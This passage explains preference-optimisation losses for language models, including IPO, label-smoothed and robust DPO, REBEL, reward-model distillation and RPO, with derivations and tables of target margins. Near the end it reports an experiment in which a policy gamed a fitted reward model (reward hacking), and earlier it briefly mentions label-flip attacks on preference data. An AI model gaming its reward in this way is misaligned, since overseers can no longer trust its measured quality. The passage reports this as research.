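A dataset contains labels, not win rates. To get from one to the other, write $a(y)$ for $\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$, so that $\rho = a(y) - a(y')$, and $p_y$ for $p(y\succ\mu)$. The optimal policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(\rho - \frac{p_y - p_{y'}}{\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

and it is the only minimiser if $\mu$ and the reference policy cover the same responses. Azar and colleagues replace $p_y - p_{y'}$ with the label $I$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise.

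For a single pair this substitution looks wrong. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and all three responses equally common, the middle response beats the worst 73% of the time, so the average label is 0.73, but their win rates differ by only 0.20. The substitution works on average over the dataset. Expanding the square shows that the policy affects the two versions differently only through the cross-terms, and these turn out to be equal:

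$$\mathbb{E}[\rho\,(p_y - p_{y'})] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[a(y)p_y] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[a(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_y] = \mathbb{E}[a(y)(2p_y-1)],$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho\, I] = \mathbb{E}[a(y)p_y] - \mathbb{E}[a(y')(1-p_{y'})] = \mathbb{E}[a(y)(2p_y-1)].$$

The first line uses the fact that the average win rate of $\mu$ against itself is one half.

Each comparison can now enter the loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the target for $\rho$ is $1/\tau$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The average of the two squares is

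$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\rho - \tfrac1\tau\right)^2 + \rho^2\right] = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss, $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. With $\beta = 2\tau$, this is the squared loss $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ from the classification family, up to a constant factor.

The derivation requires $y$ and $y'$ to be independent draws from the same source. Olmo 3 pairs a large model's response with a small model's, and Apertus 1.5 pairs the best response with the worst, so neither meets this condition. IPO would still have a fixed target on such data, but the policy that minimises the loss might not be the one that best trades off win rate against KL divergence.

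### Where the margin settles

When the first response in a pair wins a fraction $p$ of many comparisons, the optimal scaled margins from the classification family give $\rho = \frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logistic loss and $\rho = (2p-1)/(2\tau)$ for IPO. The table compares these values of $\rho$ at $\beta = 0.1$. For near-ties, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is about $2(2p-1)$, so the two losses have almost the same optimal $\rho$ when $\tau = \beta/4$. The last column sets $\tau = \beta$.

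| Fraction preferring the first response | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | IPO, $\tau=0.025$ | IPO, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With $\tau = 0.025$, the DPO and IPO margins diverge only as agreement approaches 100%. Raising agreement from 90% to 99% doubles DPO's margin but increases IPO's by less than a quarter.

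Azar and colleagues work out the last row for a policy that starts with equal probabilities on two responses, one of which is always preferred. The preferred response's final probability is 1 under DPO at every $\tau$, while under IPO it is $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.51 at $\tau=10$, 0.62 at $\tau=1$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the last row applies to each pair taken alone. IPO with $\tau = 0.025$ then has a target of 20 even if only 60% of annotators would prefer the better response, and for 40% of such pairs the target favours the worse one. If the policy can't tell many such pairs apart, the opposing targets average out to 4, the value in the first row. If it can memorise each pair, IPO limits the effect of a wrong label but doesn't correct it.

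Training would reach these margins if it ran to convergence, but practical runs may stop well short of that. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) therefore studies how label noise degrades generalisation after a finite number of steps, and covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

### Softened labels

The logistic loss can have a finite target too. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO, which is DPO with label smoothing, counts every pair mostly in the recorded order and slightly in the reverse order:

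$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u).$$

The softened-label loss has its minimum at $u = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.9 for an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 5%, 2.2 for 10% and 1.4 for 20%. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target margin is $u/\beta = 22$. DPO has the same margin when 90% of annotators agree, so one softened label has the effect of ten ordinary comparisons in which the preferred response wins nine.

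This target comes from replacing the exact loss with an upper bound, not from the assumption that some labels are wrong. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) starts from the probability of the recorded label, $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\sigma(-u)$. The negative logarithm of this probability is the exact maximum-likelihood loss. It keeps falling as $u$ grows, so it has no finite target for a single label. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives the conservative DPO loss. Because the logarithm is concave, this loss is an upper bound on the exact one, and it has a minimum at a finite $u$.

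Robust DPO makes a different correction under the same assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. On a single pair, however, it falls without bound as the margin grows, unlike the DPO loss, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its slope levels off at −0.125 instead of approaching zero. The next table gives the margins at which the three losses settle for $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

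| Fraction of labels favouring the first response | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 15.2 | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | 22.0 | no limit |

If 10% of labels really are flipped, a recorded fraction of 0.6 corresponds to a true fraction of 0.625, and the correct margin is 5.1. The noise has already made the preference look weaker, and conservative DPO weakens it further. Robust DPO is therefore the better estimator when many labels cover the same comparison, but conservative DPO is safer when the policy can fit each label separately.

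The two corrections also change how much one wrong label can alter the gradient. Flipping a pair's label shifts the DPO gradient by $\beta\nabla\rho$ whatever the current margin, because $\sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(-u)$ sum to 1. In a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights up to normalisation, $\nabla\rho$ is constant, so the shift doesn't depend on the weights. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property to build defences against an adversary who can flip a limited number of labels. Trimming the objective worked well against attacks on the highest-impact labels, although the guarantees hold only for log-linear policies. With the smoothed loss, the shift is $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta\nabla\rho$, which is 20% smaller than DPO's at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Robust DPO removes the bias but makes the shift 25% larger than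 DPO's at the same $\varepsilon$.

### A bandit with three responses

Azar and colleagues tested IPO and DPO on sampled labels using a bandit, a choice among options with no prompt. The options are three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, ordered from worst to best. The dataset contains each pair once, with the better response winning, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy consists of three adjustable scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Azar and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

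DPO converged to always choosing $y_3$ at every tested value of $\tau$. IPO stayed closer to the uniform policy when $\tau$ was larger. Solving for the IPO optimum on these three pairs gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.45 at $\tau=1$ and 0.96 at $\tau=0.1$.

Tang and colleagues reran the test with six classification losses at $\beta=1$. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses made the policy deterministic, while the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses kept it closer to the reference. The first three losses have a nonzero slope at every finite margin, while the slopes of the other three reach zero at $u=1$. For the squared loss, the exact optimum gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.56. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are zero once each neighbouring pair has a margin of 1, which gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.67.

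Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses behave reasonably well when preferences are not deterministic. A population of annotators does rarely have deterministic preferences, but a dataset with one label per pair is deterministic even if the annotators would disagree. Their argument therefore holds only if the policy cannot fit every pair separately.

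Two other experiments by Azar and colleagues are weaker evidence. In one, they report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero at every $\tau$, while the reduction under IPO depends on $\tau$. But the dataset they print contains only two comparisons, both between the other two responses, which win one each. Neither loss has any gradient with respect to the third response's score on this dataset, so the reported curves presumably come from data in which it lost at least once.

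The other experiment has four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau=0.1$ IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute the difference to the 99% preference. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled comparisons ranks responses by total wins, and the fourth averages 2.25 wins per round against 1.49 for the first. The exact DPO optimum therefore also favours the fourth, and the reported difference probably comes from the sampling or the training run.

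### One target for every pair

A fixed target applies to the change from the reference policy, so a policy can meet it and still rank the rejected response above the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens at zero IPO loss if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability. In the running example, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so zero loss reduces that gap only to 15, and the rejected response is still about three million times as likely as the preferred one. Reversing the order at zero loss would require $\tau$ below 0.025.

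A fixed target also doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, doesn't keep either response's own probability near its reference value.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point to a conflict between the targets. Suppose the three-response bandit has a uniform reference policy and a target margin of $m$. If the dataset contains only the neighbouring pairs, $(y_1,y_2)$ and $(y_2,y_3)$, IPO can give each pair a margin of exactly $m$, which puts $y_3$ $2m$ above $y_1$.

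Now add the label that $y_3$ beats $y_1$. This pair also has a target of $m$, but its margin is already $2m$, so the squared loss pulls the two responses together. By symmetry the neighbouring margins stay equal. Calling each of them $d$, the total loss is

$$2(d-m)^2 + (2d-m)^2,$$

with its minimum at $d = \frac23 m$. The separation between the best and the worst response has shrunk from $2m$ to $\frac43 m$, even though the new label agrees with the ranking. The effect grows with the length of the chain. For $n$ responses, the separation is $(n-1)m$ with neighbouring pairs only and $2m(n-1)/n$ with all pairs. With ten responses it drops from $9m$ to $1.8m$.

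Fisch and colleagues consider this backwards, since an extra win for $y_3$ should increase confidence that it is better than $y_1$. By IPO's own objective, though, $\frac43 m$ is correct. If $\mu$ is uniform and ties count as half a win, $y_3$ has a win rate of 5/6 and $y_1$ of 1/6. Dividing the difference by $\tau$ gives $\frac{2}{3\tau}$, which is $\frac43 m$ because $m = \frac{1}{2\tau}$. The dataset with a missing pair is the one whose solution differs from the IPO optimum. The objection applies better to win rate as a measure of quality, because under IPO a difference in win rate can't separate two responses by more than $2m$, however many steps lie between them.

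The conflict depends on the loss penalising margins above the target. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses don't, so both remain at zero with a separation of $2m$ after the third pair is added. Conservative DPO penalises them, but more gently. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the third pair reduces the separation from $2m$ to about $1.49m$. Fisch and colleagues tested their own alternative, pessimistic DPO, which adds to the DPO loss a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. Pessimistic DPO also has a finite target, but adding the third pair did not perceptibly change its solutions in the settings they tried.

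Fisch and colleagues show that IPO amounts to fitting a reward of 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one. If the targets instead followed reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the policy could meet all three at once.

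## Regressing on the reward gap: REBEL, reward distillation and RPO

If every response has a score, each pair gets its own target, the gap between its two scores. These targets can't conflict, because the gap between the best and the worst response is the sum of the gaps in between. REBEL, reward-model distillation and Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) all train the scaled margin $\beta\rho$ to match the reward gap $\Delta r$. They bring back the separate reward model that DPO removed, but the policy still learns by ordinary supervised training.

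### From the optimal policy to a regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same inverted formula as DPO. Subtracting it for two responses to a prompt cancels the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ and leaves $\Delta r = \beta\rho$. If the rewards are known, training can fit the policy to this equation directly, with the squared error as the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\rho - \Delta r)^2\big].$$

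At this point DPO needs the Bradley-Terry model to turn a reward gap into the probability of a label. The regression uses no preference labels, so it makes no assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, because swapping them flips the sign of both $\rho$ and $\Delta r$.

The loss on a pair is zero when $\rho$ equals its target, $\Delta r/\beta$. The table shows two pairs at $\beta = 0.1$. Its last column applies each target to the running example, where the reference policy's log-probability is 20 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one.

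| Reward gap | Target margin | Change in the odds | Chosen minus rejected log-probability at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 times | −19 |
| 3 | 30 | $10^{13}$ times | +10 |

The nearly tied pair barely moves, while the pair with the large reward gap changes order. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ would give both pairs a target of 5, and DPO would give neither pair a finite target.

### How REBEL works

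Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as a reinforcement learning algorithm to replace PPO. PPO keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. REBEL drops the value network, along with PPO's rule for clipping large updates. It takes a reward function, a starting policy $\pi_0$, a coefficient $\beta$ (which the paper writes as $1/\eta$) and a second source of responses $\mu$. Round $t$ has four steps:

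1. For each prompt, sample one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another from $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself.
2. Score both responses.
3. Minimise the squared loss, using $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.
4. Take the result as $\pi_{t+1}$ and start the next round from it.

The changes accumulate because the reference policy is updated each round. If every fit is exact, $T$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/T$. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give probabilities of about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), the one-round optimum at $\beta = 0.5$. With more rounds, the probability of the highest-reward response would approach 1.

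To prevent this, Gao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in most of their language experiments, $\kappa\log[\pi_t(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ with $\kappa = 0.05$. If $a_t$ is the log-ratio of $\pi_t$ to $\pi_0$, up to a constant for each prompt, an exact round gives

$$a_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\right)a_t + \frac{r}{\beta},$$

which settles at $a = r/\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is smaller than $\beta$. That is the KL-penalised optimum with coefficient $\kappa$, so $\beta$ affects only the speed. At their setting of $\beta = 1$, each exact round closes 5% of the remaining distance.

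In the paper's main language experiments, both responses in a pair come from the current policy, so the method is online. One additional experiment is closer to offline training. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated five responses, a reward model scored them, and Gao and colleagues paired the best with the worst. They repeated this for three rounds, each over the whole dataset. The first round used a fixed set of pairs from the starting model, and they trained their DPO baseline on the same pairs.

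With a fixed dataset and a single round, $\pi_t$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss is the one Fisch and colleagues call reward-model distillation. Evidence about "REBEL" can therefore concern either an online algorithm or an offline loss, and an advantage of the online algorithm may come from its fresh samples.

### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

Suppose a round fits the reward gap of every possible pair exactly. Then $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ and $r$ differ by the same constant for all responses to a prompt, and taking exponentials gives

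$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This update is mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits each step by a distance suited to the quantity being changed, which for probabilities is the KL divergence. The expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. If rewards are bounded, the KL divergence between successive policies is also bounded.

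Real policies can't match every pair, so Gao and colleagues also work out what happens after a single approximate step. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the log-probability of a response changes by about $g(y)\cdot\delta$, where $g(y)$ is its gradient. Substituting this into the loss gives a linear least-squares problem:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,(g(y)-g(y'))\cdot\delta - \Delta r\big)^2\Big].$$

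Replacing a nonlinear least-squares problem with its linear version and solving that exactly is one step of the Gauss-Newton method. The smallest solution is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,A(y)\big].$$

$A(y)$ is the advantage, the response's reward minus the current policy's average reward for that prompt. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $g(y)g(y)^\top$, and $F^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. Both averages are over an even mixture of responses from $\pi_t$ and $\mu$. This update is the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method from 2001. It measures a step's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, so two weight changes with the same effect on the output count as equally large.

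The natural policy gradient is impractical for language models because $F$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. REBEL avoids this matrix by running gradient descent on the original squared loss. Pairing responses also reduces noise on a finite sample, because each response's gradient is multiplied by its reward minus the other response's reward. A prompt therefore doesn't produce a large update just because all its responses score highly.

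### What the regret bound guarantees

The bound for REBEL assumes that each round predicts reward gaps well on average, for pairs drawn in the same way as the training data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest mean squared error in any round. Then at least one of the $T$ policies has an expected reward within

$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}} + \sqrt{10\,C\,\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

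of any comparison policy $\pi^*$. Here $A$ is a bound on the advantages and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. The first term is the cost of stopping after $T$ rounds, and the second is the cost of imperfect fits.

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ makes any response more likely than $\mu$ does. It multiplies the error because a badly predicted reward can have little effect on the average error if the response is rare under $\mu$, but $\pi^*$ may produce that response often. If $\pi^*$ makes each token of a 300-token response 1% more likely than $\mu$ does, $C$ is already about 20. If $\mu$ never produces a response that $\pi^*$ uses, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

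The proof also assumes that one response in each pair comes from $\pi_t$. Gao and colleagues allow another source, but the bound then includes a second coefficient that measures how well that source covers $\pi_t$. A fixed dataset would therefore have to cover every intermediate policy as well as the target policy.

The theorem shows what REBEL depends on, but for language models its bound is too loose to guarantee the result of a practical training run. With $10^{1500}$ possible responses, $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 3,450, and reducing the first term to 0.1 at $A = 1$ would take about 1.4 million rounds. Much of this comes from assuming that the starting policy is uniform over all strings. The proof also works with the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$, and a divergence of 30 would reduce the count to 12,000 rounds. For the second term to be 0.1 at $C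 = 20$, the typical error in a predicted reward gap would have to be 0.007.

Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to preferences that no reward function can express, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reward becomes the response's win rate against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. IPO also uses a win rate, but against a fixed source of responses. The extended method has a similar guarantee of approaching a policy that no other policy beats on average, but it requires $\mu$ to cover every possible rival policy instead of one comparison policy.

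### Distilling a reward model offline

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises the offline loss also maximises the KL-penalised reward, provided that the policy can be any distribution and the pairs cover every possible response. The reward can come from any source, as long as it is finite, and doesn't have to fit the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, because it scores the responses only once, before training, and the scoring is easy to parallelise. The loss doesn't use labels, so the training data can also include pairs that nobody has compared.

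The usual approach would be to train a reward model on the preference dataset and then score the same pairs with it. This adds no new information about which responses people prefer, but the reward model keeps the reward gap on each pair finite, as in two-stage RLHF, so the policy's loss has a minimum. Fisch and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 in which separate reward models predicted preferences more accurately than the implicit rewards of DPO policies.

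Full coverage is as unrealistic here as it was for DPO, and, as with IPO, a finite target doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

The true rewards don't help when the policy class is too small, either. In the earlier one-weight example, where 98% of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO with $\beta = 1$ raised the weight $\theta$ to 0.91 and made the best response, B, less likely. Regressing on the true reward gaps also gives $\theta = 0.91$, because the same pairs dominate the squared loss and the model can't match all the gaps at once.

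REBEL's fresh samples fix this case. With both responses sampled from the current policy and $\beta = \kappa = 1$, successive rounds move $\theta$ from 0 to −0.50, −0.75 and −0.87, and it then settles at about −1, which is the RLHF solution. As B becomes more likely, it appears in more of the sampled pairs, so its reward has more influence on the fit. The reward function is the same, so the difference from 0.91 comes from the sampling.

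### RPO and the choice of distance

Squared error is only one way to compare $\beta\rho$ with a target. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, allow any distance $D$ and add a scale $s$ for the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\beta\rho \,\|\, s\,\Delta r\big)\big].$$

They work at the chip company NVIDIA, which introduced an earlier version of RPO in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model. Besides the squared distance, they use a Bernoulli KL divergence. It turns the scaled margin $u = \beta\rho$ and the target $t = s\Delta r$ into win probabilities, $\sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(t)$, and compares those:

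$$D(u\,\|\,t) = \sigma(t)\log\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sigma(u)} + \sigma(-t)\log\frac{\sigma(-t)}{\sigma(-u)}.$$

Dropping the terms that don't depend on the policy leaves $-\sigma(t)\log\sigma(u) - \sigma(-t)\log\sigma(-u)$. This is the conservative DPO loss with an assumed label error rate of $\sigma(-t)$. The KL version of RPO is therefore label smoothing in which the reward model sets the amount of smoothing for each pair. With $s = 1$, a reward gap of 0.1 gives an error rate of 47.5%, and a gap of 3 gives 4.7%.

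If $t$ is infinite, $\sigma(t) = 1$ and only $-\log\sigma(u)$ remains, which is DPO. Other choices of target recover further losses.

| Distance | Target for $\beta\rho$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli KL | infinite | DPO |
| Bernoulli KL | $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for every pair | conservative DPO with error rate $\varepsilon$ |
| Squared | 1 for every pair, with $\beta = 2\tau$ | IPO |
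| Squared | $\Delta r$ | reward distillation, or one round of REBEL |
| Bernoulli KL | $s\,\Delta r$ | NVIDIA's original RPO |

In these terms, DPO treats every chosen response as infinitely better than the rejected one, and IPO treats every pair as having the same gap. Sun and colleagues also list SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ as a special case, using a reference "policy" that isn't a valid probability distribution. That correspondence looks wrong, because a reference policy can only add a term to a response's log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by the response's length.

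The framework extends to more than two responses per prompt. When these responses are sampled from the current policy, the squared version has the same gradient as RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

For a single pair, both distances have their minimum at $u = t$, but they penalise errors differently. The table gives the loss at several scaled margins, using half the squared error as the squared distance, as Sun and colleagues do.

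| Target $t$ | Scaled margin $u$ | Squared distance | Bernoulli KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.10 |

The squared distance penalises overshooting a target of 3 as much as undershooting it by the same amount. The Bernoulli KL gives only a small penalty for predicting 6 instead of 3, because the implied win probability rises only from 95% to 99.8%.

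The two distances also have different optima when the policy can only give two pairs the same reward gap. Suppose one pair has a target gap of 0 and the other a target gap of 6. The squared distance is smallest at the average of the targets, which is 3. The Bernoulli KL averages the corresponding win probabilities, 50% and 99.8%, and is smallest at a gap of 1.1. A single overestimated gap therefore moves the policy less under the KL version.

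### Errors and scale in the reward model

All of these targets depend on accurate reward scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 1 in the reward gap moves the target margin by 10, or a factor of 22,000 in the odds. If a reward model slightly favours length, by 0.01 per token, then two equally good responses that differ by 100 tokens have a reward gap of 1, and the policy learns to favour the longer one by a margin of 10. Under DPO, a wrongly labelled pair has no finite target, so regression at least limits the error. But a reward model's bias applies to every pair, whereas an annotator's mistakes may partly cancel across a dataset.

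The reward scale $s$ also matters, since not every reward model measures gaps in log-odds. Under the squared distance, multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by 10, so only one of $s$ and $\beta$ needs tuning. Under the Bernoulli KL, $s$ and $\beta$ have different effects. Sun and colleagues tried values of $s$ from 1 to 100 with the Bernoulli KL. At $s = 100$, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes a target of 10, which implies a win probability of 99.995%. The loss is then practically DPO on any pair with a gap of 0.1 or more, and retains little information about the size of the gap.

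In the Llama 3 experiment, Gao and colleagues used raw reward scores and set $\beta$ to $10^{-6}$ in the first round, $10^{-4}$ in the second and $10^{-2}$ in the third. In the first round, a score gap of 0.001 sets a target margin of 1,000, and one pass over the data is very unlikely to bring the policy close to that target. The loss then mainly pushes each margin steadily, in proportion to its score gap. The theory of exact fits therefore has little bearing on this round, even though it is the closest of the three to offline reward distillation.

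Sun and colleagues measured how much the quality of the reward model can matter. They used NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and had it rate responses from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained policies online against either the judge or a reward model that started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was fitted to the judge's preferences. The figures below are for the KL version with four responses per prompt, on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data.

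| Policy size | Win rate over the starting model, trained with the judge | Trained with the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 70 billion | 85.7% | 52.9% |

The fitted model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, a problem known as reward hacking. Online training is probably a harsher test than offline training, because an online policy can discover new responses that the reward model overrates. On a fixed dataset, the reward model's errors can affect training only through the pairs already in the dataset. The offline runs in the same study don't measure the effect of those errors, since their scores came directly from the judge.

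### Training against a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues respond to this weakness by replacing the single reward model with a set $S$ of plausible ones. The policy should do well even under the least favourable member of the set:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in S}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes differences in overall level between the reward models. A small set of reward models may not contain a good one, but if the set is too large, some model in it will penalise almost any change and the policy will stay at the reference.

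According to their main theorem on this objective, the best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ among the policies that are each optimal for a member of $S$. However, the theorem doesn't hold for every finite set. Its proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires $S$ to contain all weighted averages of its members.

For example, the reference policy might give two responses equally often, while one reward model scores them 1 and 0 and the other scores them 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for each model gives the response it scores higher 73% of the time. Under the other model, that policy loses 0.23 in reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.11, for a total of −0.34. The reference policy scores 0 and is the true optimum, but the theorem excludes it. The theorem would allow it if the set also contained the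 average of the two reward models.

The training loss is simpler than the objective:

$$\min_{r\in S}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\rho-\Delta r)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

In each batch, the policy regresses on whichever reward model it already matches best, while the second (KL) term keeps it near the reference policy. The KL term has a pessimistic effect even with one reward model, because the solution is then the policy closest to the reference among all those whose implicit reward gaps are within some error of the reward model's.

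Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model from 2023. They treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the ground truth and used it to relabel all the data. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, to create a false link between length and quality. For the family version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

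When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling the family of five reward models was generally best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. Pessimistic DPO, which has the KL term but no reward model, did no better than the distilled versions, so the reward model's scores seem to matter more than the extra penalty. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the gain was small. The family version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

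The family helped because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and built reward models that varied in their response to it. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy most often matched reward models with the opposite bias. The researchers also tried a family of checkpoints from one reward model's training run, which did not require knowing the problem in advance, and found no improvement.

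## How strongly each loss weights a pair

Training on a pair would end at its target margin, but many offline runs stop long before that. What the policy has learned by then depends on the size of the gradient that each pair contributed.

### The common form of the gradient

DPO, IPO and the other losses built on the margin are all functions $f$ of $u = \beta\rho$. REBEL and RPO also depend on the reward gap, but that is a constant during training. By the chain rule, the gradient on one pair is

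$$\nabla f(u) = f'(u)\;\beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The reference policy is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and matters only through $u$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the weights of the model by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\big(-f'(u)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The pair weight is $-f'(u)$. The bracketed term depends on the policy and the two texts but not on the loss, so at a given $\beta$, the gradients of two losses for the same policy and pair differ only in the pair weight.

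For DPO the pair weight is $\sigma(-u)$, the probability under the policy's implicit rewards that the rejected response wins, so it equals the policy's prediction error on the label. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate. Removing the weight gives the loss $f(u) = -u$, which has a constant slope, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin still gets full weight in the gradient.

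Both responses receive the same coefficient with opposite signs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls the part that lowers a response's likelihood a negative gradient. In the paper's experiments, methods that use a negative gradient or sample from the policy generally did better than offline methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses.

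### The slope of each loss

The table gives the pair weight for a pair that the policy misranks ($u=-2$), one that it hasn't moved ($u=0$), and two that it ranks correctly.

| Loss | Pair weight $-f'(u)$ | $u=-2$ | $u=0$ | $u=2$ | $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\sigma(-u)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if $u<1$, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $2(1-u)$ | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
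| Truncated quadratic | $2\max(0,1-u)$ | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | $2\sigma(-u)^2\sigma(u)$ | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

Only comparisons along a row mean much. Doubling a loss doubles its whole row, and halving the learning rate undoes that.

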